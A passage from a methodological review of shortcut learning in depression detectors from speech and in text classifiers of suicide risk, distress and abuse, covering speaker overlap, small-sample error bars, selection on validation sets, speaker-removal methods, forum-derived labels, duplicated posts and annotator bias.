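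### Testing on a whole new dataset

Good performance on a held-out site or dataset shows that something the detector learned carries over to the new data, but that could be a shortcut present in both the training and held-out data, such as recording all patients in clinics and all controls elsewhere. Poor performance can have any of the causes described in the previous section, and some types of score can make those causes look the same.

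Ishikawa and Duke tested a text detector that had an F1 of about 0.95 on CMDC, the Chinese dataset it was built for. On E-DAIC, its macro F1 was 0.238, exactly what it would get by labelling all 275 people as depressed. That score is the average of an F1 of 172/361 = 0.476 for the depressed class and zero for the other. On MODMA, another Chinese dataset, its macro F1 of 0.265 also matches the score from giving everyone the same label. Its AUC there was 0.672, so it may have ranked people somewhat better than chance and failed mainly because its threshold was wrong. But with only 36 people, chance alone could produce AUCs between about 0.30 and 0.70.

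### Error bars based on people

The official DAIC-WOZ test set has 47 speakers. If a detector scores 70% on it, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 47), or about 13 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Always answering "not depressed" would also score 70%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 320 speakers.

F1 and AUC have no equally simple formula, but a bootstrap works for any score. Researchers draw 47 times at random from the 47 test speakers, allowing repeats, and keep all of each drawn speaker's predictions. They recompute the score, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two detectors, they compute the difference in score on each draw, so that both are scored on the same people. The range reflects uncertainty from the choice of test speakers, but not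 from the choice of training speakers or any earlier selection.

Repeating training with different random seeds tests whether training is stable, but not whether the result would hold for other people. *WPG-MoE* (2026), which detects depression from social media posts, reports an interval of 0.743 to 0.755 for one F1 score, based on five seeds. The interval is narrow because every run used the same test users.

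For a related reason, repeated cross-validation can produce intervals that are too narrow. Ten rounds of five folds give 50 scores, but their training sets overlap heavily. A standard correction, which Datta and Miranda Soberanis use, replaces the usual variance of the average, σ²/*J*, with σ²(1/*J* + *n*test/*n*train), where *J* is the number of scores. With 50 scores and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the factor multiplying σ² rises from 0.02 to 0.27, making the interval about 3.7 times as wide.

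Detectors' rankings are even less certain than their scores. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 detectors on E-DAIC and compared how they scored in cross-validation and on the 56 official test participants. The best detector in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test set, and the best on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When Ishikawa and Duke resampled the test participants, the apparent winner came first only 32.3% of the time.

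### Choosing the best result on 35 people

The DAIC-WOZ development set, which earlier sections call the validation set, has 35 people. Researchers use it to choose settings, random seeds and when to stop training. Suppose 20 versions of a detector are each 70% accurate in the long run and make independent errors. On 35 people, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the best of 100 such versions would score about 88%. On new people, the chosen version will still average about 70%. Real versions of one detector make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as researchers try more settings.

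Zuo and Mak report much lower macro F1 on the test set than on the development set. Their own detector, which is designed to discard speaker information, fell from 0.805 to 0.601. DepAudioNet fell from 0.610 to 0.380, below the 0.41 a detector would score by always answering "not depressed". Zuo and Mak took the 0.380 from a later paper, so a difference in implementation may have contributed to the drop.

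In each run of their own detector, Zuo and Mak trained for up to 500 passes through the data and used the development score to decide when to stop, so every run benefited from a choice made on the 35 people in the development set. Picking a lucky seed does not explain the fall in the detector's score, because both figures are averages over 20 seeds. Reporting only the best seed, which reached 0.838 on the development set, would have raised the development figure by another 0.03. A plain classifier trained with the same procedure fell by a similar amount, from 0.710 to 0.500.

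Zuo and Mak instead blame a serious mismatch between the development and test sets. Both explanations are plausible, and the official split alone is not enough to distinguish them. Researchers could repeatedly divide the 189 participants at random, make every choice on the development portion and then score the test portion. Random division removes any systematic mismatch, so if scores still fell on average from development to test, selection would have to be the cause.

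Selecting on the test set is worse still, because no unused data remain to measure how much the score is inflated. In its main comparison, *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) reports each model at the training stage with the highest test F1, and calls the results optimistic upper bounds. Its MODMA test set has ten speakers, so each misclassified speaker lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold reviewed, only 20 reported a score on a held-out test set, and 54 relied on a single training run.

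## Methods for removing a shortcut and their measured effects

Researchers can address a shortcut when they collect the recordings, prepare the input, train the detector or compute its prediction. Only careful collection also guards against unidentified confounds. At the later stages, researchers must know which confound to target, such as background noise, and some methods also need labels for it, such as each speaker's identity or gender.

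### Shared rooms and more speakers

A detector cannot use the patients' room as a cue if the controls were recorded in the same room. A well-designed collection would record patients and controls in the same rooms, in mixed order, with the same task and microphone, and the interviewers would not know who was a patient. If every room had the same share of depressed speakers, a predictor given only the room would have an AUC of 0.5, however strongly the room affected the sound. Assigning people to rooms at random would also protect against differences the team had not noticed, although some would remain by chance in a small sample.

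The case for shared conditions rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. No depression study described here recorded people under both shared and separate conditions and compared the resulting detectors. The nearest evidence is from the chest X-rays described earlier, where a network trained on two hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia did about as well on images from a third source as on the pooled test set. However, shared equipment and surroundings may not be enough. Everyone in the Spanish Parkinson's recordings reportedly had both, yet silence still predicted the diagnosis better than chance.

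The evidence on recruiting more speakers is more direct. *Speech-Based Depression Prediction Using Encoder-Weight-Only Transfer Learning and a Large Corpus* (Harati, Shriberg and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 10,932 Americans who talked to a speech application about their lives and filled in the PHQ-8 in the same session. No speaker appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The best detector had an AUC of 0.78 on the development set and 0.79 on the test set, without the sharp falls seen on DAIC-WOZ. The test set had about 1,500 sessions, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03. The same AUC on the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set would have a margin of about 0.15.

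Despite the large sample, the same network had a test AUC of only 0.63 before Harati and colleagues pretrained part of it to recognise words in about 1,000 hours of audiobook-style reading. The matching development and test scores do not rule out a shortcut, because a cue such as gender would work equally well in both sets. Harati and colleagues partly attribute the matching scores to matched data. Using one application for everyone should at least have prevented the problem of recording only the patients in a clinic. Outsiders cannot easily check for other confounds because the recordings belong to Ellipsis Health, the company that employed the researchers.

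### Disguising the voice

Teams that already have their recordings can try to remove the cue from the audio, as denoising removed much of the background noise in the Pitt corpus. For speaker identity, they can use voice conversion to make everyone sound like the same person. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement*, converted all the DAIC-WOZ participants to the voice of one British speaker and retrained DepAudioNet. Its macro F1 on the 35 validation speakers rose from 0.608 to 0.624, which they interpret as support for the idea that speaker features had biased the detector. But conversion changed only the balance of the detector's errors, which totalled 13 both times. The detector missed 5 cases and raised 8 false alarms before conversion, and missed 3 and raised 10 after, the only combination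 that gives the second score.

In *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of disguising voices so that hospitals could share recordings. They retrained a depression classifier on each altered version of the recordings and tested it on new speakers. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy and, in the second column, the error rate of a program that tried to match altered interviews to the original speakers, where 0.5 is chance.

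| Alteration | Speaker-matching error, ANDROIDS interviews | MODMA | ANDROIDS, interviews | ANDROIDS, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.782 | 0.853 | 0.699 |
| Pitch shifted by three semitones | 0.319 | 0.787 | 0.852 | 0.640 |
| Vocal resonances shifted (linear prediction) | 0.362 | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| Vocal resonances shifted (spectral stretching) | 0.177 | 0.795 | 0.825 | 0.745 |
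| Voice converted to another speaker's | 0.483 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.724 |
| Speech resynthesised from a transcript | 0.431 | 0.842 | 0.896 | 0.516 |

With 52 people in MODMA and just over 110 in each ANDROIDS task, the margins of error are about 6 to 11 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest change is the fall to 0.516 when a speech synthesiser read out transcripts of the ANDROIDS reading task. Resynthesis keeps the words but discards the speaker's voice, rhythm and pauses. Everyone had read the same fable, so the words held almost no information about who was depressed.

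Voice conversion preserved the timing of the original speech but almost none of its pitch pattern (the average correlation with the original was 0.05). It also made the recordings much cleaner. The classifier still reached 0.724 on the reading task, which suggests that much of the usable information in that task is in the timing of speech. That would fit the evidence linking depression to slow speech and long pauses.

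The classifier that scored 0.896 on resynthesised interviews no longer had access to the speaker's voice or the room, but it may still have had a stronger shortcut in the interviewer's words. Cui and colleagues list ANDROIDS among the recordings with more than one speaker, so the transcripts probably included those words. Watawana and colleagues had found that a classifier could identify the ANDROIDS patients almost perfectly from text attributed to the interviewer.

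Cui and colleagues also built an AI agent that chooses an alteration for each dataset that hides the speaker well enough and lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than three percentage points. This rule is reasonable for sharing useful data but poor for removing shortcuts, because an alteration that destroys a shortcut should lower accuracy, and the agent would reject it.

### Training against a speaker classifier

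Adversarial training leaves the recordings alone and discourages the detector from representing the speaker. It works as follows:

1. An encoder converts a segment of speech into a vector.
2. A depression classifier predicts the diagnosis from this vector, with an error of *L*dep.
3. A speaker classifier tries to name the training speaker from the same vector, with an error of *L*spk.
4. Training adjusts the speaker classifier to reduce *L*spk.
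5. The speaker classifier's gradient, which shows how to change the vector to reduce *L*spk, reaches the encoder with its sign reversed. The encoder therefore learns to reduce *L*dep while increasing *L*spk.

The encoder's overall loss is

*L* = *L*dep − λ*L*spk

where λ sets how strongly it tries to hide the speaker. With encoder weights θ and learning rate η, each training step is

θ ← θ − η(∂*L*dep/∂θ − λ ∂*L*spk/∂θ)

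The speaker classifier is only needed during training. In DAIC-WOZ, where each participant has only one session, it can also identify people by their room or microphone position, so training also pushes the encoder to suppress those cues.

Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to depression detection in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*. On the 35 DAIC-WOZ validation speakers, it raised macro F1 by 0.006 to 0.027, depending on the input features. On 507 speakers from CONVERGE, a large collection of interviews with Chinese women, the gains were 0.003 to 0.028. They chose the λ that worked best for each model, often as small as 0.000001. A measure of how well the speakers could be told apart fell by only 3 to 15% in five of the six comparisons, so most of the speaker information remained.

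Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023), in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, penalised the early layers of the network more heavily than the later ones. On the same 35 speakers, macro F1 rose from 0.633 without adversarial training to 0.709 with a uniform penalty and 0.735 with the uneven one. These scores correspond to 12, 9 and 8 mistakes. They did not report results on the test set.

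Their update rule also differs from the steps above because it reverses the gradient for every layer, including those of the speaker classifier. The classifier can then increase *L*spk just by misidentifying speakers, even if the encoder discards no speaker information.

### Gains that shrink on the test set

In their 2024 paper, Ravi and colleagues point out another weakness. *L*spk has no upper limit, so training to maximise it can become unstable. They proposed three alternatives that push the speaker classifier towards giving every training speaker the same probability. One version minimises

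*L*eq = average over segments of Σₘ (1/*M*) log[(1/*M*) / *q*ₘ]

where *M* is the number of speakers and *q*ₘ is the probability given to speaker *m*. This loss is zero when all the probabilities are equal, so it has a definite target. In early experiments with a related loss, the speaker classifier learned to output equal probabilities whatever its input, while the encoder kept its speaker information. They added random noise to the target to prevent this.

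They tried all four methods on nine combinations of features and network. The best validation result, a macro F1 of 0.80, came from five networks that voted on each person. They describe it as the highest from DAIC-WOZ audio alone. Averaging the same five networks' outputs instead gave 0.58. On the 47 test speakers, the same combination of features, network and removal method scored 0.460, compared with 0.515 without speaker removal.

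The test results overall are slightly more encouraging. Speaker removal raised macro F1 in 30 of the 36 comparisons, and the average rose from 0.464 to between 0.488 and 0.501, depending on the method. However, labelling the 47 people by coin toss would score about 0.48. The 36 comparisons are also far from independent, because they share the same test speakers and only nine baseline models.

Two things probably made the validation gains look better than they were. Ravi and colleagues tuned λ separately for each model, so every version with speaker removal had several chances to do well on the 35 validation speakers, while its baseline had one. They also describe some tiny improvements as statistically significant, including one extra correct answer among 35 people. That difference could not be significant in a test that counts people, so they presumably counted segments.

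On EATD, adversarial training helped a detector find 6 of the 11 depressed test speakers instead of 4, with no extra false alarms among the other 68. This improvement is more useful, but it again comes from only two speakers.

### Adversarial training on new speakers

Yeh and colleagues provide a better test of whether adversarial training removes the speaker shortcut, because they ran it both with and without speaker overlap. If the method works, overlap should help the detector less, and accuracy on new speakers should hold up or improve. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with adversarial training.

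| Model | Pretrained network | Accuracy on new speakers | Advantage from speaker overlap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec, linear layer | Frozen | 54.06% → 57.59% | 22.7 → 18.3 |
| Wav2vec, linear layer | Fine-tuned | 58.74% → 62.36% | 38.9 → 32.4 |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Frozen | 57.28% → 59.38% | 5.0 → 7.7 |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | 58.68% → 54.76% | 8.3 → 0 |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Frozen | 64.47% → 55.90% | 11.8 → 23.7 |
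| Wav2vec-SLS | Fine-tuned | 70.31% → 66.57% | 28.0 → 29.9 |

Accuracy on new speakers rose in three models and fell in three, including both versions of the most accurate one. With only 38 test speakers, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The advantage from speaker overlap also shrank in three models and grew in three. It disappeared only in the fine-tuned XLS-R model, which had apparently started assigning every speaker the same label.

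The adversarial versions also have an extra layer that compresses the vector, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. In the frozen models, the pretrained network cannot change, so only this layer can remove speaker information. Even so, the results give little reason to expect adversarial training to fix a detector that relies on recognising speakers. Yeh and colleagues also conclude that a substantial gap remains.

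### Giving the speaker's identity to a decoder

Zuo and Mak wanted to avoid the instability of adversarial training, so they removed the encoder's need to represent the speaker instead of punishing it for doing so. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The encoder reduces 1,536 wav2vec measurements of a response, *x*, to a vector *z* of 256 numbers. The decoder receives *z* together with a code for the speaker, *u*, and produces the reconstruction

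*x̂* = Dec(Enc(*x*) + Proj(*u*))

where Proj converts the code into a vector of the same length as *z*. The decoder already knows who is speaking, so the encoder can save its limited space for other information. If *z* is too long, it may carry the speaker's identity anyway, and if it is too short, it may lose the signs of depression.

A separate classifier predicts depression from *z*. Its errors do not change the encoder, which learns only from how well the decoder reconstructs the input. This is meant to stop the encoder from recovering the speaker's identity as an easy way to fit the training labels. After training, the detector uses only the encoder and the classifier, so it can run on new speakers, who have no code.

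Zuo and Mak measured the contribution of each part by removing it. The macro F1 scores are averages over 20 random seeds.

| Version | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.710 | 0.500 |
| Autoencoder without the speaker code | 0.787 | 0.560 |
| Full method | 0.805 | 0.601 |
| Full method, with classifier errors also training the encoder | 0.662 | 0.480 |

On the test set, compression accounts for 0.060 of the 0.101 gain, and the speaker code accounts for the other 0.041. Zuo and Mak report that the full method is significantly better than each alternative, but their significance test covers variation between random seeds, not between people. With 47 speakers, a difference of 0.041 amounts to about two people.

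Letting the classifier's errors train the encoder had the biggest effect, lowering the test score to 0.480 even though the decoder still received the speaker code. Zuo and Mak conclude that the encoder had learned to recognise speakers, and a plot of six speakers shows that their vectors formed much more distinct groups. However, an encoder that learns from the depression labels can overfit to any accidental feature of 107 people, so speaker identity may explain only part of the drop.

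### Subtracting the effect of gender

The counterfactual method of Hu and colleagues acts on the detector's final score, though it requires an extra model during training. Balancing the training data by gender had cost them almost half their recordings, and they wanted to keep them all. They train one small model that sees only the participant's gender and another that sees gender and audio. For each class, depressed and not depressed, the first produces a score *G* and the second a score *F*. The debiased score is

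log σ(*G* + *F*) − log σ(*G* + ε)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ε is a learned constant that stands in for *F* when there is no audio. The first term is the ordinary prediction, and the second is what the system would predict from gender alone. If the audio is uninformative, so that *F* equals ε, the two terms cancel and the participant's gender no longer favours either diagnosis.

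On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, where gender does not predict depression, accuracy rose from 68.1 to 70.2% for one network and from 80.9 to 83.0% for the other. Each gain amounts to one more person classified correctly out of 47.

The correction had a much clearer effect on who was flagged. The published ratios and accuracies imply that the first network flagged 11 women and 4 men before the correction and 6 women and 8 men after it, while the second went from 10 women and 5 men to 7 women and 9 men. The correction removed the tendency to flag women more often and may have slightly overshot, though one or two people would account for the overshoot. Another method, which created artificial training examples by mixing the features of people with the same gender and diagnosis, left both networks flagging women about 1.4 times as often as men.

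The subtraction removes only what the gender-only model has learned. The other model also receives gender, both directly and through the voice, and may still use it. The method also requires a confound whose effect carries over to new people. A model given only the training speakers' identities could not predict anything about a new patient, so there would be no speaker effect to subtract.

### When the signal is part of the voice

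The review *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* lists slower speech, longer pauses, flatter pitch and loudness, unclear articulation, and jitter and shimmer among the signs of depression. Many of these traits also distinguish one healthy person from another. Dumpala and colleagues found that vectors designed to recognise speakers carried some information about depression in new speakers, so removing everything that helps recognise a speaker may also remove that information.

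When a disorder affects the voice itself, altering recordings to remove a shortcut can also remove signs of the disorder. One dataset that Cui and colleagues used contains people with a paralysed vocal-fold nerve and healthy controls, all saying the same German sentence. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.901 on the original recordings to 0.830 after voice conversion and 0.473 after resynthesis. Depression is less tied to the sound of the voice, but a detector that relies on voice quality would face the same problem.

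The usual datasets make the conflict worse, because each speaker has only one label. Let *S* be the speaker, *Y* the label and *Z* the detector's vector. *S* determines *Y* in the training data, so

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *S*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If *Z* revealed nothing about the training speakers, it would reveal nothing about their diagnoses either. Even a vector containing only the diagnosis would let a classifier name the right one of 107 speakers 1.9% of the time, twice the level of chance. Adversarial training therefore has to stop partway, which may be why such small values of λ often worked best. Zuo and Mak's speaker code has a similar problem. It tells the decoder everything that stays constant in a person's speech, including any constant effect of depression, so the encoder has no particular reason to keep that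 effect.

A fall in speaker identification can also overstate how much speaker information a method has removed. Wang and colleagues reported a fall from 42.3% to 4.7% with their method, but they had trained the speaker classifier on vectors from the original detector. Retraining a detector can rearrange its vectors, and a classifier trained on the old arrangement will then fail even if every speaker remains distinct. Ravi and colleagues found signs of this in a detector based on WavLM. After adversarial training, their measure of how well speakers' identities were masked reached 84%, but by a different measure the new vectors separated the speakers better than the old ones had.

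A probe trained on the altered vectors or recordings is a fairer test of whether speaker information remains. Cui and colleagues tested their agent's output with a speaker-matching program trained on anonymised speech. The program's average error rate was 0.338, so it could still link recordings to speakers better than chance. A detector may use whatever speaker information remains, as the wav2vec model that identified 67% of speakers may have done.

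Recording the same people both when they are depressed and when they are well would reduce the conflict between removing speaker identity and keeping the signs of depression. If every training speaker contributed equal amounts of speech from both states, identity would no longer predict the label. Recognising a voice would then not help the detector in training, so there would be less of a shortcut to remove.

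## Text classifiers of distress and abuse

A text classifier never hears a voice or a room, but its training data can contain similar shortcuts. Researchers and companies use such classifiers to find suicide risk in forum posts, acute distress in conversations with chatbots, and abuse on social media. The confounds in depression speech have rough counterparts in text:

| Depression speech | Text | How it could reveal the label |
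|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Author | One person writes many posts, most with the same label |
| Recording channel | Platform or forum | Distressed posts come from one forum and the rest from another |
| Interviewer's questions | Topic, keywords or a chatbot's replies | Researchers search for positive examples by keyword |
| Source of the label | Annotator | Annotators with different standards receive different kinds of text |
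| Gender, age or accent | Dialect | Annotators call one dialect offensive more often |

### Labels taken from the forum

In many datasets of suicidal posts, a post's label depends only on the forum where it appeared. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts. Those from the forum r/SuicideWatch counted as suicidal and those from the forum r/teenagers as not suicidal. BERT, a widely used language model, reached an F1 of 97.4% after training on these labels.

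The classifier only has to tell r/SuicideWatch posts from r/teenagers posts, and the two forums differ in users' age, subject and tone. A post about homework, for example, probably comes from r/teenagers. Labelling posts by forum also gives the wrong label to a suicidal teenager's post on r/teenagers and to a post asking r/SuicideWatch how to help a friend.

Song and colleagues also tested their classifiers on 1,605 posts that a language model had written to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. Because every post in this set is suicidal, a program that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. GPT-5 with a deliberately oversensitive prompt got an F1 of 99.5%. On the Reddit posts, its recall of 99.98% and F1 of 70.96% imply that about 45% of the posts it flagged came from r/teenagers. The team's own system did well on both sets, but the synthetic posts cannot show whether it distinguishes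 indirect suicidal thoughts from harmless metaphors.

*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists substitute labels and the lack of a proper control group among the common limitations of this research, but both problems persist. In *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling*, Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) assign each of 54,412 posts a mental health condition based on its subreddit. One of their five "conditions" is r/offmychest, a forum where people unburden themselves. Their method corrects doubtful emotion and topic labels but leaves the condition labels unchanged. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) compares mental health forums with forums on politics, sports, travel and bicycle touring, so a post's topic is a clue to its label.

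Combining data from different platforms creates a similar problem. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) describes a classifier whose cyberbullying examples typically came from Twitter and whose mental health examples often came from Reddit. It cites an error analysis to confirm that the classifier does not rely on the platform. The most common errors were between related mental health classes, such as anxiety and stress. But a classifier that relied on the platform would make the same errors, because knowing that a post came from Reddit does not help separate two Reddit classes. A better test would use bullying and distress posts from the same platform.

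Some datasets avoid the most obvious forum cue. All the posts in *RSD-15K* (2025) come from r/SuicideWatch, so a classifier cannot infer the level of risk from the forum. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) instead uses what people wrote before their first post in r/SuicideWatch. This keeps posts from that forum out of the positive class, but it also labels everything a person wrote earlier as positive, even if it was cheerful or trivial.

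Labels based on an author's diagnosis have the same weakness. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) compared tweets that people had labelled for distress with tweets labelled automatically, according to whether their author had reported a diagnosis. A classifier based on writing style had a macro F1 of 0.701 on the human labels and 0.504 on the automatic ones. A classifier based on short sequences of characters scored 0.661 and 0.522. Hassan concludes that vocabulary helps predict automatic labels, while style helps predict human labels. However, 48% of the automatically labelled tweets are positive, so random guessing would also score about 0.50. A simpler explanation is that a diagnosis reveals little about any single tweet.

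### Keywords, topics and the chatbot's replies

*Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) reports that most datasets of suicidal ideation start from a keyword search. This can make the labels easy to predict from the keywords alone. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) searched an adolescent forum for tags such as "suicidal". The researchers read the posts they found and judged that 569 expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 138 did not. They then added 1,300 negative posts, chosen partly because they lacked those tags and several related phrases. A rule that checked only for the search tags would therefore label about 93% of the 2,007 posts correctly.

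A rule that flagged every post found through the tags would catch all 569 positives with 138 false alarms. It would be 93% accurate, with an F1 of 1,138/1,276 = 0.89, even though it could not distinguish a suicidal post from any other post about suicide. A classifier given the text without the tags would have a weaker version of this cue. Reporting results separately for the 138 difficult negatives would show whether it had learned more than the topic.

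Broader topics can work the same way. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Interpreting Topic Representation in Suicide Ideation Detection Models*, note that depression, anxiety and relationship problems are often over-represented among suicidal posts, so a classifier may treat these topics as enough to indicate suicidality. It may also overlook people whose despair concerns racism or immigration, because training data rarely cover those topics.

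Researchers often mask keywords to check for this shortcut, but the check works only if the classifier could have used the keywords. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, compared posts from anxiety forums with posts from r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. Terms such as "panic" or the names of medications appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others, yet masking them lowered F1 by only 0.6 points, from 89.3%. Utsa takes this as evidence that the classifier does not depend on keywords. But its only inputs were 13 summary measures, such as sentiment, length and the rate of words like "I" and "my", so masking individual words could hardly affect it.

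The pronoun measures alone gave an F1 of 87.0%. They may reflect anxious self-focus, but people on r/AskReddit mostly ask strangers questions, which requires fewer uses of "I". Utsa also checked the measures on 35 DAIC-WOZ participants, and 9 of the 12 measures differed in the same direction as on Reddit. If the measures were independent and unrelated to distress, at least 9 would match by chance about 7% of the time. The pronoun difference was not significant in the interviews.

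In chatbot conversations, the chatbot's replies are the closest counterpart to Ellie's questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines. A distress classifier trained on whole conversations could learn to detect the helpline number, and would then only repeat the chatbot's judgement. Training a classifier on the chatbot's replies alone would show how strong this cue is.

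OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about a user's earlier conversations that the company keeps for a limited time. OpenAI uses them because a request can look harmless until one knows what the person wrote before. These notes raise a similar issue, though, because a classifier that reads one may simply repeat the earlier assessment. Researchers should therefore also measure how well the classifier does for users without a note.

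A text's topic can also be legitimate evidence. Anthropic uses a classifier to decide when to show a banner with crisis resources on Claude.ai, and it flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide. Flagging a novelist's suicide scene is correct for this purpose, but would be a false positive if the company used the same classifier to count users in distress.

### Repeated authors and copied posts

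Utsa found that allowing the same authors in the training and test data raised F1 by only about 0.7 points. This gain is far smaller than in the speech experiments, but memorising authors was also much harder. The anxiety posts came from 86,880 authors, who wrote fewer than two posts each on average, and 13 summary measures can hardly identify a person. The control posts also lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is hard to rule out overlap among their authors. A large language model trained on many conversations from a few users could gain much more from such overlap.

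Altered copies of a post can link training and test data even more closely than a shared author does. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were copies with some words replaced or deleted. The schizophrenia class was the most extreme, with 34,500 copies made from 500 original posts.

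After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. Near-duplicate detection software flagged 29.1% of the test set, but 30.0% of the remaining records still shared an original post with a training record. Boulila and colleagues then kept each original and its copies in the same set and tested only on originals. F1 for schizophrenia was between 0.62 and 0.77, whereas they describe it as close to 1 when copies are spread across the sets. They also cite a 2026 study by Hammad and Rababah, in which macro F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 after a similar correction.

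The selected three-model system had a macro F1 of 0.844 on the corrected split and 0.792 on the posts that never named a condition. Labels still depended largely on the forum, so even the lower score measures how well the system recognises where people post.

### Recognising the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested BERT on three language-understanding datasets in which paid workers had written the questions or sentences. Giving BERT the identifier of the worker who wrote each example raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although one of the three gains was not statistically significant. BERT could also identify many of the most productive workers from their writing.

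Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from workers who had written none of the training data. In OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some workers had just written harder examples, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of one worker's examples into the training data. In OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty came from the worker's absence from the training data.

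These workers wrote the text, whereas people who label distress usually judge text that somebody else wrote. The input therefore doesn't contain the annotators' own phrasing, and a classifier can identify them only if they receive different kinds of text. For example, if the annotator who most readily labels distress handles all the night-time conversations, the classifier could learn to associate insomnia with distress partly because of who labelled the conversations that mention it. Assigning conversations to annotators at random would break this link. Synthetic data are closer to the case that Geva and colleagues studied, because one language model may write thousands of examples in a recognisable style.

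Random assignment does not help if all the annotators share a misunderstanding. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a computer science lecturer and four undergraduates labelled 2,499 posts, using criteria that psychology experts had validated. Keeping some annotators' labels out of the training data would reveal differences among the five, but not an error they all made. The criteria also assign the lowest risk level to any post that does not explicitly mention suicide, so a classifier that learned them perfectly would still miss indirect warnings.

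### Dialect and abusive language

A classifier can learn to use dialect as a shortcut when annotators misread it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with abuse labels in widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by others. Annotators labeled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect or the author's likely race, so part of the association came from the annotators.

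A follow-up in 2022, *Annotators with Attitudes*, linked the problem to annotators' beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

This shortcut is harder to detect than the gender shortcut in DAIC-WOZ, where the labels came from a questionnaire and didn't depend on how people sounded. If annotators mislabel a dialect throughout a dataset, a classifier that copies their mistake still scores well on new authors. To detect the mistake, researchers would need people who know the dialect to relabel a sample, and would then need to compare false alarm rates between dialects.

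### An example with 600 conversations

Suppose a company collects 15 chatbot conversations from each of 40 users, 600 in total, and five people label them for acute distress. Ten of the users are distressed in 12 of their 15 conversations and the other 30 in only one each, so 150 conversations, or 25%, are positive.

If the company randomly puts 20% of the conversations in the test set, almost every test conversation will have an author who also appears in the training data, as happened with the randomly split DAIC-WOZ segments. A program could then recognise the author of a test conversation and give that author's usual label, whatever the conversation is about. It would be right about 90% of the time, with an F1 of about 0.80. A program that always answered "not distressed" would be right 75% of the time, with an F1 of zero.

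With an author split, the company trains on 32 users and tests on the other eight. The program has no usual label for a new user, so it loses its advantage. It also no longer benefits from recognising a partner's name or an upcoming court date that recurs in one user's conversations.

The author split does not remove differences between the labellers. If each labeller handles all the conversations of eight users, holding out one labeller at a time also holds out that labeller's users. A low score could then mean either that the classifier fails on new users or that the labeller has a different standard. To separate these explanations, all five labellers should label a shared sample, and the company should assign the remaining conversations to them at random.

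The result is also very uncertain because there are only eight test users. If the classifier is 80% accurate on the 120 test conversations, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. If it gets either all of a user's conversations right or all of them wrong, the margin is about 28 points. A standard compromise is to divide the number of conversations, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per user and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same user's conversations. With ρ = 0.3, the 120 conversations are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, and the margin is 16 points.

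Doubling the number of conversations from each test user would leave the margin at about 16 points, while doubling the number of test users would reduce it to about 12. The share of positive test conversations would also depend on which users are drawn. About one in 13 random draws of eight users would include none of the ten who are often distressed, so only 7% of the test conversations would be positive. About one in 11 would include at least four of them, raising the share to 43% or more. Testing on five groups of eight in turn would use all 40 users, but that is still a small sample.

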